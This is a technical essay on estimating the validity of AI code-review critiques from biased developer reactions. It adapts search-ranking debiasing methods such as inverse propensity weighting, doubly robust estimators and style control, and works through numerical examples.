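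Exposure can be estimated even when each critique appears only once. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that if chance decides which results stay at position 1 and which move to position k, the two groups have the same average relevance. The ratio of their click rates is then the ratio of exposure at the two positions, and no search has to occur twice. In the same way, a team could randomly assign 1,000 different minor critiques to inline or collapsed placement and compare acceptance rates. Random placement doesn't separate the effect of reading a critique from the extra trust users may give it in a prominent position, so that trust needs its own correction.

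Showing each critique only once is a bigger problem for validity. One reaction is weak evidence about a critique, so the estimate has to be for a class of critiques or come from a model that uses features. Both approaches need to account for the code as well as the comment. For example, two comments might use the same words to warn about missing error handling, but one could be wrong because the calling function already handles the error.

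Search companies can often use old experiments instead of running new ones. Agarwal and colleagues combined logs from several ranking systems. If two systems would put a result in different positions, they treated it as if an experiment had swapped its position. Each system must have received the same mix of searches, which a randomized product test guarantees. Comparing April's logs with May's may not work because the mix can change between months. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to exposure that varies with context, which would suit critiques if authors open collapsed comments more often than reviewers do.

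However, the search method assumes that both systems arrange the same results. Two versions of an AI reviewer may write different critiques of the same code, so a difference in acceptance could come from the writing rather than the placement. Teams can borrow the method most safely when the same model wrote the critiques for both versions of the display rules. They can then run both sets of rules on each stored critique to see where each would have placed it.

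### Choosing an experiment

| Randomize | What it identifies | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Placement (inline or collapsed) | Relative exposure of the two placements | Interruptions by minor critiques, or useful ones that are harder to find |
| Order (of comments or files) | Relative exposure of each position | Related points may end up far apart |
| Delay (now or an hour later) | Effect of timing; how many faults authors fix unprompted during the delay | Rework, and some critiques that arrive after the merge |
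| Withholding of low-stakes critiques | How many fixes the critiques caused | Some small faults stay in the code |
| Release of critiques normally withheld | How users react to what the filter removes | More false alarms |

Random placement is the best first experiment for most teams because it directly tests the two explanations of the 54% and 18%. Order is easier to vary if the tool swaps only neighboring comments, and many small swaps can still allow comparisons between the top and bottom of a list. Readers divide their attention among the comments in a review, though, and Meta found that reviews took longer as the tool displayed more suggestions. If moving minor critiques inline draws attention away from severe ones, comparing comments within one review will be misleading. Assigning whole pull requests to one layout or the other avoids this but requires more pull requests.

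Randomly withholding some critiques helps measure how often critiques cause repairs, which randomizing their placement does not. Suppose authors repair the fault within a week for 30% of the minor critiques they receive and for 12% of the minor critiques the tool randomly withholds. The critiques then caused repairs in about 18% of cases, and the authors would have made the other repairs anyway. This difference helps measure how useful the critiques are, but it doesn't show whether those that caused no repair were wrong or unread.

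Releasing some withheld critiques provides data that no reweighting can supply. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) points out that corrections for position work only for items that users had some chance of seeing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the randomness in users' clicks to evaluate a new ranking from the logs of a fixed one. This method also requires that every item users might click under the new ranking had some chance of a click under the old one, and a withheld critique had none. Showing even 1% of the withheld critiques would give the team some evidence about the kinds that its filter removes. The team could start with critiques that only just failed the filter, although those would reveal little about the rest.

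All these experiments take time and try users' patience. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, object that random ordering puts poor results at the top of the page and that engineers must repeat the experiment whenever users' behavior changes. They propose estimating exposure and relevance together from ordinary clicks. But their method was one of the three that Chen and colleagues tested on unconnected positions, and its relevance estimates correlated with the truth at only 0.71. Joint estimation can reduce how much randomization a team needs, but it can't connect positions that the data leave unconnected.

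Experiments that hide or delay critiques should exclude serious warnings. If a tool withholds a warning about SQL injection and the developer merges the code, attackers may steal the data of customers who never agreed to take part. The tool will sometimes rate a dangerous fault as minor, so its severity ratings aren't a sufficient safeguard. The team should exclude whole categories, such as security and data loss, and have a second check on the rest. It can also show the withheld critiques before the merge, after measuring what developers fixed without them.

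The team can learn about exposure without hiding severe critiques. It can move a random share of minor critiques inline and compare the two placements, while every severe critique keeps its prominent position. The estimate might not apply fully to severe critiques, since people may be more willing to open a collapsed comment marked "critical". To study severe critiques directly, the team can give a random share of them extra exposure, for example by repeating them in the review summary. If the reminder raises acceptance from 54% to 60%, some developers had probably missed the first warning, although a few may have read it and acted only after the reminder.

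## Correcting for critiques nobody read

Even a careful log records no reaction to most critiques. In the 239 projects that Lin and colleagues studied, CodeRabbit posted 332,693 comments on particular lines of code, and developers replied to 31,073 of them (9.3%). The 56.3% rejection rate covers only the comments with replies. Estimating a rate for all the comments requires assumptions about the other 301,620.

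### How much silence leaves open

The rejection rate depends heavily on that assumption. Developers rejected 17,500 comments in their replies. If they would have rejected none of the comments they left unanswered, the rejected share of all comments is 17,500 / 332,693, or 5.3%. If they would have rejected every one, the share is 319,120 / 332,693, or 95.9%. Any figure in between is also consistent with the replies. A larger log with the same reply rate wouldn't narrow this range, because the width of the range equals the share of comments without a reply.

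Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered, but that rate may be too high for the unanswered ones. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees may feel obliged to explain.

Published statistics often adopt one extreme or the other. Zhao's inference that Bugbot's unresolved findings were false positives treats silence as rejection. The opposite reading is tempting with a figure in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the company's AI reviewer in March 2026. Anthropic's own engineers mark less than 1% of its findings incorrect. Anthropic offers this as evidence that engineers largely agree with the tool, and it does show that they seldom object. But it isn't a false-positive rate. A false finding enters the count only if an engineer reads it, recognizes the mistake and takes the trouble to mark it:

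share marked incorrect = share that are wrong × share of wrong findings that engineers mark

If engineers mark 1% of a tool's findings as wrong, the true error rate could be 1%, with engineers marking every mistake, or 20%, with engineers marking only one mistake in twenty.

The same calculation makes CodeRabbit look very accurate. Lin and colleagues used developers' replies to class 7,570 comments as false positives, which is 24% of the comments with replies but only 2.3% of all the comments CodeRabbit posted. Anthropic's reviewer may well be better, since its agents try to verify each bug before reporting it. Expert checks on a random sample of the unmarked findings would show how many mistakes the engineers had missed or ignored.

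### Counting each acceptance more than once

A lack of response to a critique is easier to interpret if we know how often people read critiques of that kind. Inverse propensity weighting uses these reading rates to estimate how many valid critiques went unread. Suppose for now that a reader accepts a critique exactly when it is valid, and consider 1,000 critiques in the last file of a pull request, of which 30% are read (exposure θ = 0.3) and 60% are valid (validity γ = 0.6).

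1. Of the 1,000 critiques, 600 are valid.
2. Users read 30% of the critiques. If reading has nothing to do with validity, they read 30% of the valid ones, which is 180.
3. They accept those 180, so the log shows an acceptance rate of 18%.
4. Each acceptance therefore represents 1 / 0.3 = 3.33 valid critiques: itself and 2.33 that nobody read.
5. Counting each acceptance 3.33 times gives 180 × 3.33 = 600 valid critiques, or 60%.

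Of 1,000 critiques at the top of the review, where θ = 0.9, users accepted 540. Weighting each acceptance by 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 again gives 600. The raw acceptance rates of 54% and 18% both become 60%.

The general proof is short. Let A be 1 if the user accepts the critique and 0 otherwise. Under the borrowed equation, A is 1 with probability θ × γ, so the expected value of A/θ is

E[A/θ] = (1/θ) × θγ + 0 × (1 − θγ) = γ

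If critiques differ in exposure and validity, the expected value of each critique's A/θ is its own γ. The expected value of the average A/θ over the log is therefore the average validity. This makes the average an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be right on average if the data were collected many times.

Individual labels are still wrong. An accepted critique in the last file gets a label of 3.33, which isn't a probability, and a valid critique that nobody read gets 0. The errors cancel only when you add up many critiques or train a model on them.

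Joachims and colleagues proved the corresponding result for rankings. They score a ranking by how far down it places the relevant results, and divide each clicked result's contribution to the score by the probability that the user examined that result. Results without clicks contribute nothing, so the method doesn't require knowing whether they were irrelevant or unseen.

### The weights in a training loss

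A reward model learns from individual examples, so it needs the correction in its training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Suppose the model predicts that a critique is valid with probability p. With true labels, the usual penalty is −log p if the critique is valid and −log(1 − p) if it is invalid. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, replaced the missing labels with weights:

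loss = (A/θ) × (−log p) + (1 − A/θ) × (−log(1 − p))

Since A/θ has expected value γ, the expected loss is γ × (−log p) + (1 − γ) × (−log(1 − p)). This is the same as the expected loss with true labels.

| Reaction | Weight on "valid" | Weight on "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, top of the review (θ = 0.9) | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| Accepted, last file (θ = 0.3) | 3.33 | −2.33 |
| Not accepted, either place | 0 | 1 |

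The negative weights are needed to correct for valid critiques that the loss counts as invalid. Of the 1,000 critiques in the last file, 820 have no acceptance, and the loss counts each of these as a full example of an invalid critique. Only 400 are invalid. The other 420 are valid critiques that nobody read, and the log doesn't show which ones they are. The negative weights on the 180 accepted critiques remove this surplus in total, since 180 × −2.33 = −420.

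This causes trouble when a large neural network can memorize its training examples. For an accepted critique in the last file, the second part of the loss is −2.33 × (−log(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches 1. Training can then keep lowering the loss by pushing p closer to 1 for a few accepted critiques, without learning anything about the rest. Squared error avoids this problem because, with these weights, it amounts to fitting the prediction to A/θ. Saito and colleagues used squared error in their test on real data. A team can also cap predictions below 1.

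### What the proof takes for granted

The correction assumes that P(accept) = θ × γ, but some readers refuse valid critiques, as the prototype developer did, and some accept invalid ones. These errors need a separate correction. Search engineers can tolerate some of these errors because, as Joachims and colleagues proved, random clicks on irrelevant results don't change which ranking comes out best, so long as the error rates are the same at every position. But the errors do change the estimated values, and a validity label is one of them.

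The exposures also have to be right, including their overall scale. If the team set θ to 0.15 in the last file instead of 0.3, the estimate would be 120%. An impossible estimate reveals the error, but most errors in θ produce plausible estimates.

Exposure must also be above zero, at least for valid critiques. If a critique is withheld, the average silently counts it as invalid, or omits it if the log covers only posted critiques.

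Finally, among critiques with the same θ, whether a user reads a critique must be unrelated to whether it is valid. Step 2 of the example relied on this condition, which is the hardest to check.

### How well the weights worked in search

In 2016, Joachims and colleagues tested the weights with a simple linear ranking model. They took search results that experts had rated and simulated users who examined the result at rank r with probability 1/r. The simulated users also clicked on 10% of the irrelevant results they examined, so about a third of all clicks were mistakes. As the number of clicks grew, the model trained with weights approached the performance of one trained on the expert ratings. The model trained without weights hardly improved, because the additional clicks had the same bias.

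They also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21, and used the change in clicks to estimate exposure. They trained on 21 days of ordinary clicks, about 7,200 in total, and compared rankers two at a time by showing users a mix of both rankers' results. The weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker on 87 searches, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

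The same contest between two AI reviewers would show only which one gets more critiques accepted, so a team that wants to measure whether the critiques are valid needs to compare them with expert verdicts.

How the team estimates θ matters too. Saito and colleagues tested their loss on song ratings, using a test set of randomly chosen songs so that exposure couldn't distort the result. Their method ranked songs better than two earlier methods on most measures. But they had no record of exposure, so they inferred it from each song's popularity, which also reflects how much people like the song. They suggest this may be why their method did worse than a rival at choosing a single top song among the rarer ones. A team that inferred exposure from acceptance rates would make a worse version of this error, because it would attribute the acceptance of good critiques to their placement.

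### When a few acceptances carry all the weight

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. Saito and colleagues' variance formula gives γ(1/θ − γ) for A/θ on a single critique, so the variance grows quickly as exposure falls. The table gives the typical error of the estimate from 1,000 independent critiques that are valid 60% of the time.

| Exposure | Expected acceptances | Each counts as | Typical error (standard error) |
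|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 540 | 1.11 | 1.8 points |
| 0.3 | 180 | 3.33 | 4.0 points |
| 0.02 | 12 | 50 | 17 points |

At an exposure of 0.02, one accidental acceptance adds five percentage points to the estimate.

The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a floor under θ before dividing. With a floor of 0.1, each acceptance in the last row counts 10 times instead of 50, and the typical error falls from 17 points to about 3. But the expected estimate falls from 60% to 12%, because 12 acceptances now represent only 120 valid critiques. Clipping always errs toward treating unread critiques as invalid. A floor of 1 is the same as using no weights.

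Search engineers accept this trade. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small exposures did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot. They were ranking results, and the order can still be good when the values are somewhat distorted. But a label meant as a probability is badly wrong if clipping changes it from 60% to 12%. A team that uses clipping should report how many critiques fall below the floor and check those critiques separately.

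Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, developed an alternative that relies partly on a second model. A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction and uses the observed reactions to correct it. The standard version compares the prediction with what happened in each case where the person received the treatment. Here the treatment is reading, and nobody knows which of the silent users read the critique. Oosterhuis's solution is to use the probability of reading instead. In a simplified form without trust bias,

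estimate = m + (A − θ × m) / ρ

where m is the model's prediction of validity from the content, θ is the exposure of the placement the critique received, and ρ is the average exposure over the placements it could have received, after any clipping. The product θ × m is the acceptance rate one would expect if the prediction were right, so the second term measures how far the reactions depart from it.

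The earlier critiques had an exposure of 0.02 and a floor of 0.1. If the model predicts a validity of 50% for them, the expected acceptance rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. The true rate is 1.2%, so the estimate averages 0.5 + (0.012 − 0.01) / 0.1 = 52%, compared with 12% from clipping alone. The typical error stays at about 3 points, but most of the estimate now comes from the model, so a poor prediction would distort the estimate much more here than in a placement that people read.

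Without clipping, the benefit depends on varied placement. If a critique could have appeared in only one place, ρ equals θ, the prediction cancels out, and the estimate is A/θ as before. Many AI reviewers place critiques by fixed rules, so they would gain nothing. Suppose instead that the tool chooses at random between an inline placement (θ = 0.9) and a collapsed one (θ = 0.3), which makes ρ = 0.6, and that the model predicts 40% when the true value is 60%. The estimate averages 70% for the inline critiques and 50% for the collapsed ones, which gives the correct 60% overall.

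The doubly robust estimator gives less protection than its name suggests. It tolerates wrong predictions if the placement probabilities are right and clipping has no effect, and it tolerates wrong placement probabilities or clipping if the predictions are right, but in both cases the exposures must be right. Oosterhuis also proved that, with the right exposures, the estimator has no more bias or variance than inverse propensity weighting if every prediction lies between zero and twice the true value. Any prediction meets that condition for critiques that are valid 60% of the time. For critiques that are valid only 10% of the time, the prediction must be below 20%, so the main risk is a model that overestimates how often bad critiques are valid.

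In simulations of a search page with five results, the doubly robust method needed fewer than a million logged page views to match what inverse propensity weighting achieved with a billion. The simulated users behaved exactly as the estimator assumed, and the same search results could appear repeatedly. AI critiques rarely recur, so it is uncertain how much data the method would save for them. When data were limited, the prediction model alone often beat inverse propensity weighting, which suggests that a team with a small log should build a good model of validity before refining the weights.

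### Learning exposure and preference together

All these methods need θ in advance. Wang and colleagues tried to do without it in ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on reactions to chatbot answers, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They use copying as their example of a reaction and divide users' responses into four groups, which the log doesn't record:

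| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes the answer** | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| **Dislikes the answer** | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

Only the top left group is visible. Training alternates between guessing the groups and improving the guesses:

1. One small neural network predicts the probability p that the user likes the answer. Another predicts the probability t that the user is inclined to act. Both take their input from the same language model, which stays fixed.
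2. Every copied answer goes in the top left group. Each uncopied answer is divided among the other three according to p and t. If p = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the chance that the user liked an uncopied answer is 0.6 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.18) = 51%.
3. The two networks then train on these shares as if they were labels. The uncopied answer counts as 51% liked and 49% disliked.
4. The new predictions give new shares, and the process repeats.

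No weight is ever negative, so the loss can't run away as it can with inverse propensity weights.

Wang and colleagues proved that the training loss is unbiased if the estimated group shares equal the true ones. This condition is hard to satisfy because the shares depend on p and t, which the method is trying to learn. From copying alone, it can learn only their product. If p were 0.3 and t were 0.6, rather than the reverse, users would still copy 18% of answers, but the chance that they liked an uncopied one would be 15% instead of 51%. The identifiability problem arises again here because both networks receive the same input, so swapping their predictions for every answer would fit the log equally well.

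If the team has randomized where critiques appear, it could separate a critique's validity from its exposure, the chance that the user read it. One network could predict validity from the critique and the code, while another predicted exposure from the placement and the user's role. Changing the placement of similar critiques would then change only the predicted exposure. The team would still have to set the overall scale separately.

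ImplicitRM did well in Wang and colleagues' own tests, which measured R², the share of the variation in true preferences that a model's predictions explain. On HelpSteer, a public set of rated chatbot answers, ImplicitRM reached 0.31, compared with 0.12 for a naive model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. The best of the other methods reached 0.28, so much of the improvement over the naive model comes from recognizing in some way that users don't necessarily dislike the answers they don't copy. When the researchers kept the four groups but stopped the second network from learning, R² fell to 0.22.

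One version of inverse propensity weighting scored only 0.06, worse than the naive model. It adapted methods for explicit ratings by treating uncopied answers as negative, so its score is little evidence about the loss with weights A/θ and 1 − A/θ.

ImplicitRM also helped in later training. Wang and colleagues used reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests. On one set of adversarial prompts, a language model rated 93% of responses safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% after training with the naive reward model.

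The researchers simulated user reactions from public ratings, using the rule that ImplicitRM assumes, where a positive reaction appears only if the rating is positive and the simulated user acts. They then added or removed reactions at random until a chosen share of the well-liked answers had one. Real users' silence is less random. In the researchers' own example, people copy good factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. The experiments show that the method can recover preferences when its description of users is right, but they don't test how it performs when that description is wrong.

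ImplicitRM also assumes that positive feedback always means a positive preference, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Under this assumption, every acceptance of a critique would prove that the critique was valid. If a developer harmlessly rewrote a line after a false alarm, the model would learn that the alarm was correct, and the method has no step that could revise that label.

### What a refusal adds

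In ImplicitRM's table, users who dislike an answer leave the same blank record as users who ignore it. But a user who individually dismisses or rebuts a critique has usually read it, so the log can be used to distinguish some rejected critiques from unread ones.

If everyone who read a critique either accepted or refused it, the correction would be much simpler. Of the 1,000 critiques in the last file, readers would accept 180 and refuse 120, so the acceptance rate among read critiques would be 180/300, or 60%, and we could calculate it without knowing θ. The training loss would also be simpler, since it could give each verdict a positive weight and leave out critiques that got no response.

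Many readers never reply to a critique, and whether they reply may depend on whether they agree with it. Suppose developers read 1,000 critiques and agree with 600. They reply to 5% of those they agree with and 15% of those they disagree with. The log will contain 30 agreements and 60 disagreements, so the acceptance rate will look like 33% instead of 60%. The CodeRabbit replies could have this problem, and the replies alone wouldn't reveal it. Later edits help because they can show agreement from developers who didn't reply. A team could also ask for verdicts on a small random sample of critiques, ideally in a way that nearly everyone answers.

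Bulk actions weaken the evidence further. If a developer in a hurry closes 20 comments unread and the log counts them as 20 refusals, the estimate of exposure will be too high and the estimate of validity too low. Accepting everything with one click also records reactions to unread comments, but it makes the estimate of validity too high. A sensible rule is to treat a reaction as proof of exposure only if the user reacted to that critique individually and it had been on screen long enough to read. Bulk reactions should be grouped with critiques that got no reaction, along with a record of what the user clicked.

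### When readers differ from everyone else

Even a perfect record of who read what doesn't show how the others would have reacted. Suppose half the authors are careful. They read 50% of the critiques in the last file, and because their code is good, only 40% of the critiques they receive are valid. The other half are in a hurry. They read 10% of the critiques, and 80% of those they receive are valid. Average exposure is still 0.3 and average validity is still 60%, but the authors accept only 14% of the critiques:

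(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.14

Dividing by 0.3 gives 47%. The weights correct for the number of unread critiques but not for their being valid more often than the ones that were read. Estimating exposure separately for the two groups gives the right answer, because each acceptance then counts 2 times if it came from a careful author and 10 times if it came from a hurried one. This works only for differences that the log records, such as an author's role and experience, which are easy to save, and not for unlogged ones such as how tired the author was.

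The economist James Heckman developed a method to correct for unrecorded differences in problems such as estimating wages from data only on people who have jobs. Ovaisi and colleagues adapted it to search. One model predicts whether the user saw an item. A second model predicts clicks, using an extra input calculated from the first that represents how unusual the seen items are likely to be. In simulations, this method performed better than inverse propensity weighting when position had little or moderate influence on clicks, and worse when the influence was strong.

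The method assumes that the unexplained parts of seeing and clicking follow a joint normal distribution. It is also much more credible when some factor affects whether people see an item but not whether they would want it. Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both models, so their correction depended heavily on the assumed distribution. They also treated every item on the page as seen, at least in the first model. For critiques, random placement would provide such a factor, since it changes who reads a critique without changing whether the critique is valid. The team would still need a reliable record of who read each critique.

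A simpler approach is to collect more evidence from positions that almost everyone reads. Suppose again that readers accept exactly the valid critiques, but assume nothing about the critiques nobody read. In the last file, users accept 18% of critiques and leave 70% unread, so the share that are valid could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. At the top of the review, they accept 54% and leave 10% unread, so the range is 54% to 64%. If the critiques at the top were chosen at random, the narrower range applies to both groups.

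## Separating wording and format from substance

A developer may react to how a critique is written as well as to the fault it describes. For example, two critiques might describe the same crash, one in a single sentence and the other in three paragraphs under a headline. If developers accept them at different rates, the difference is a presentation effect.

Tone, stated confidence, a badge such as "Critical" and a button that applies a ready-made fix can all change how users react to a critique, even when its substance stays the same. So can the number and quality of the other critiques in the review. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't remove these effects, because it corrects only for critiques that nobody read.

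### Attractive titles and weak neighbors

Search users choose a result before they see the page behind it, so a plumber's advertisement can attract clicks with the words "bonded and insured" in its title even if the page is useless. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined clicks on the suggested answers that a search engine offers when a query is unclear. It compared clicks on the same answers in different positions, using 132,981 data points, and concluded that position was not the only source of bias. It cites earlier work on features such as the number of bold words in a result's description. Some papers, including *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, use "presentation bias" to mean the effect of position alone.

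The closest precedent for rewording a critique is a blind test in *Domain bias in web search*, which varied the website name people saw and asked them which of two pages was more relevant. The name reversed people's preference about 25% of the time.

Nearby results can also affect how users react to a search result. A decoy is an option that resembles another but is clearly worse, which can make the better one look more attractive. A pilot study, *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (2023), found that users were significantly more likely to click on a result that had a decoy, after accounting for its rank, the type of task and differences between users. They also rated the result as more useful. In the follow-up, *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), a simple comparison of results with and without decoys showed no significant difference. But the two groups also differed in rank, so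 the researchers had to account for position before drawing a conclusion.

Several trivial comments in a code review might make a serious one stand out, or they might lead the developer to stop taking the review seriously. The search studies don't show which is more likely. To find out, a team has to record which critiques appeared together.

### What 54,713 comments can show

Cynthia and colleagues measured how the features of a comment relate to developers' reactions in 341 Python projects on GitHub. The comments came from Copilot, Cursor and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the analysis of wording, the researchers counted a comment as useful if a person had marked it resolved or had replied with something like "done" or "fixed". They excluded comments that only an AI agent had resolved. Of the remaining 53,086 comments, 37,512 (71%) counted as useful.

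Of the comments with a ready-to-apply code suggestion, 75.5% were useful by this definition, compared with 64.6% of the others. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to the odds of a useful comment, holding the other measured features constant. A code suggestion multiplied the odds by 1.62, the largest increase for any feature. Without these controls, the odds ratio is 1.69, so the other measured features account for little of the difference.

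Longer comments were slightly less likely to be useful, mainly when they concerned functional faults. Among comments about functional faults, the median length was 480 characters for the useful ones and 634 for the rest. Length made almost no difference for comments about maintainability.

Comments with an explanation had lower odds of being useful than comments without one (odds ratio 0.59), but this may reflect what the comments were about. Only 653 comments had no explanation, and 89% of those were about surface matters such as documentation, layout and naming, which are usually easy to fix. An assistant trained to imitate this pattern might stop explaining its critiques, including those about difficult bugs.

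The same problem could account for the whole advantage of code suggestions. Suppose developers resolve 81% of comments about easy faults and 59% of comments about hard ones, whether or not there is a suggestion. Suppose also that easy faults make up 75% of the comments with a suggestion and 25% of those without. The resolution rates would then be

with a suggestion: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 59% = 75.5%

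without one: 0.25 × 81% + 0.75 × 59% = 64.5%

These are almost exactly the observed rates, although the suggestions in this example have no effect. The regression can't rule this out because it has no measure of how hard each fault was to fix. Cynthia and colleagues also ran it separately for functional and maintainability comments and found odds ratios of 1.67 and 1.46, but each group still mixes easy and hard faults. Sun and colleagues studied 16 AI review tools and found that concise comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes, but the same doubt applies to their result.

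The features also predict reactions poorly. Given a useful comment and one that wasn't useful, the regression ranks the useful one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results mostly reflect Copilot, which wrote the great majority of the comments. The same features had limited predictive power for Cursor and Codex.

Developers may also resolve a comment without using its suggestion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers in 300 projects. It counted a suggestion as adopted if later edits moved the line closer to the suggested code and the change survived into the merged version. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The projects differ from those in the Copilot, Cursor and Codex study, and a developer who fixed the problem another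 way usually wouldn't count as adopting the suggestion. Still, the gap between 75.5% and 16.6% is so large that developers probably resolve many of these comments without applying the suggested code.

Differences between readers also make reactions harder to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues classed the most active 20% of developers in each project as core and the rest as peripheral. Among the comments that developers resolved on their own pull requests, core developers resolved 78.1% of Copilot's, 58.4% of Codex's and 54.6% of Cursor's. These shares don't show that core developers are more receptive, because people who open more pull requests also receive more comments.

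The replies to unresolved comments are more informative. Core developers defended the code as a deliberate design decision in 81 of 284 discussions (29%), and peripheral developers did so in 31 of 186 (17%). Peripheral developers more often replied that the suggestion was incorrect (19% versus 11%). If a tool writes longer comments in projects with more core developers, a difference between the two groups could look like an effect of comment length.

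### Including style in the model

One correction includes style as a variable in the model of people's reactions. Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, does this for votes on chatbot answers. A user sees answers from two unnamed models to the same question and votes for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that model A beats model B equal the difference between their strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

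log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + w × z

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and w is the effect of style. The regression estimates the strengths and w together. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives a much larger z for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than for answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

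Suppose A wins 60% of the votes when its answer is twice as long as B's, 50% when the lengths are equal, and 40% when its answer is half as long. The equation fits these rates if the models are equally strong and w is about 1.2. If A usually writes more, its raw win rate makes it look better than B. But if A's answers were always twice as long, we couldn't tell from votes between the two models whether A won because it was stronger or because its answers were longer. The same identifiability problem arises when severity alone determines where a critique appears.

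Li and colleagues found that length had a larger effect than any other style feature. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and the code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because style terms are easy to add to it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version of style control that also counts emojis and sorts answers into five levels of sentiment.

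The terms need revision as the data change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking went back to the ordinary model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in a new source of votes. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

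A team could use the same approach for critiques by setting the log-odds of acceptance equal to a quality score plus w × z. It would work less well than in Arena, where voters compare two answers to the same question, so a hard question affects both. A developer usually reacts to one critique at a time, so the estimated effect of good wording can still include the effect of an easy fault.

A reward model also takes the critique itself as input, so its quality score can include the effects of length and tone even when the equation has a separate term for style. To prevent this, the team could give the quality part of the model the code and a stripped version of the critique, with the location, the claimed fault and the evidence in a standard format.

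Zhong and colleagues compared 100 comments by hand and found that AI and human reviewers identified the same kinds of problem and proposed the same kinds of fix. The AI comments added titles, severity labels, citations of automated checks and lists of other files to update. A team could remove the titles without losing much, but the citations are worth keeping because they are evidence for the comment's claim.

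### Randomizing the wording

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and they plan randomized trials. In a trial with critiques, the assistant would first settle on a finding, then write it in several ways and show the developer one version at random. Easy and hard faults would then be about equally common in every version, so the difficulty of the faults couldn't explain a large gap in acceptance between versions.

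The tool should choose which version to show when the developer opens the critique, and the text visible before that should always be the same. Otherwise, a short version might be accepted more often only because more people read it.

Suppose developers open 1,200 critiques, and the tool shows 400 of them in each of three versions. The plain version states the fault. The emphatic version adds phrases such as "You must fix this." The explained version adds an input that would trigger the fault and traces what the code does with it. Experts who see only the plain versions find 240 valid critiques and 160 invalid ones in each group.

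| Version | All accepted | Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted | Share of accepted critiques that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 192 of 400 (48%) | 144 of 240 (60%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 75% |
| Emphatic | 240 of 400 (60%) | 168 of 240 (70%) | 72 of 160 (45%) | 70% |
| Explained | 240 of 400 (60%) | 204 of 240 (85%) | 36 of 160 (23%) | 85% |

Emphasis raised acceptance by 60 − 48 = 12 percentage points. If the reactions are independent, the standard error of this difference is

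√(0.48 × 0.52 / 400 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 400) = 0.035

or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points. On the log-odds scale, acceptance rose from −0.08 to 0.41, so w is 0.49 for emphasis.

The team could use this value to correct older logs if the critiques and readers are similar. If it has enough data, it should estimate the effect separately for different kinds of critique, because the Copilot, Cursor and Codex study and Arena's experience with search suggest that the effects of style vary.

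### When wording carries substance

In the example, the explanation raised acceptance by the same 12 points as the emphasis, so a style correction based only on acceptance would give both features a w of 0.49 and remove both effects. But emphasis made developers more willing to accept both valid and invalid critiques, while the explanation helped them check the claim, so they accepted more of the valid critiques and fewer of the invalid ones.

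A validity label shouldn't be higher just because the critique includes an explanation, since explaining a fault doesn't make it real. But acceptance of an explained critique is better evidence of validity, since 85% of the accepted explained critiques were valid, compared with 70% of the accepted emphatic ones. Subtracting the same amount from both discards this information. A better correction would estimate the acceptance rates of valid and invalid critiques separately for each version, which requires expert verdicts on at least a sample.

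If the label is meant to measure usefulness, it should include the effect of the explanation. A developer who understands the fault can fix it sooner and is less likely to waste time on a false alarm. Removing the effect could teach the assistant to write critiques that are correct but hard to use. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with reasoning questions, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives the same warning about tone, because answers with positive sentiment may also be better answers.

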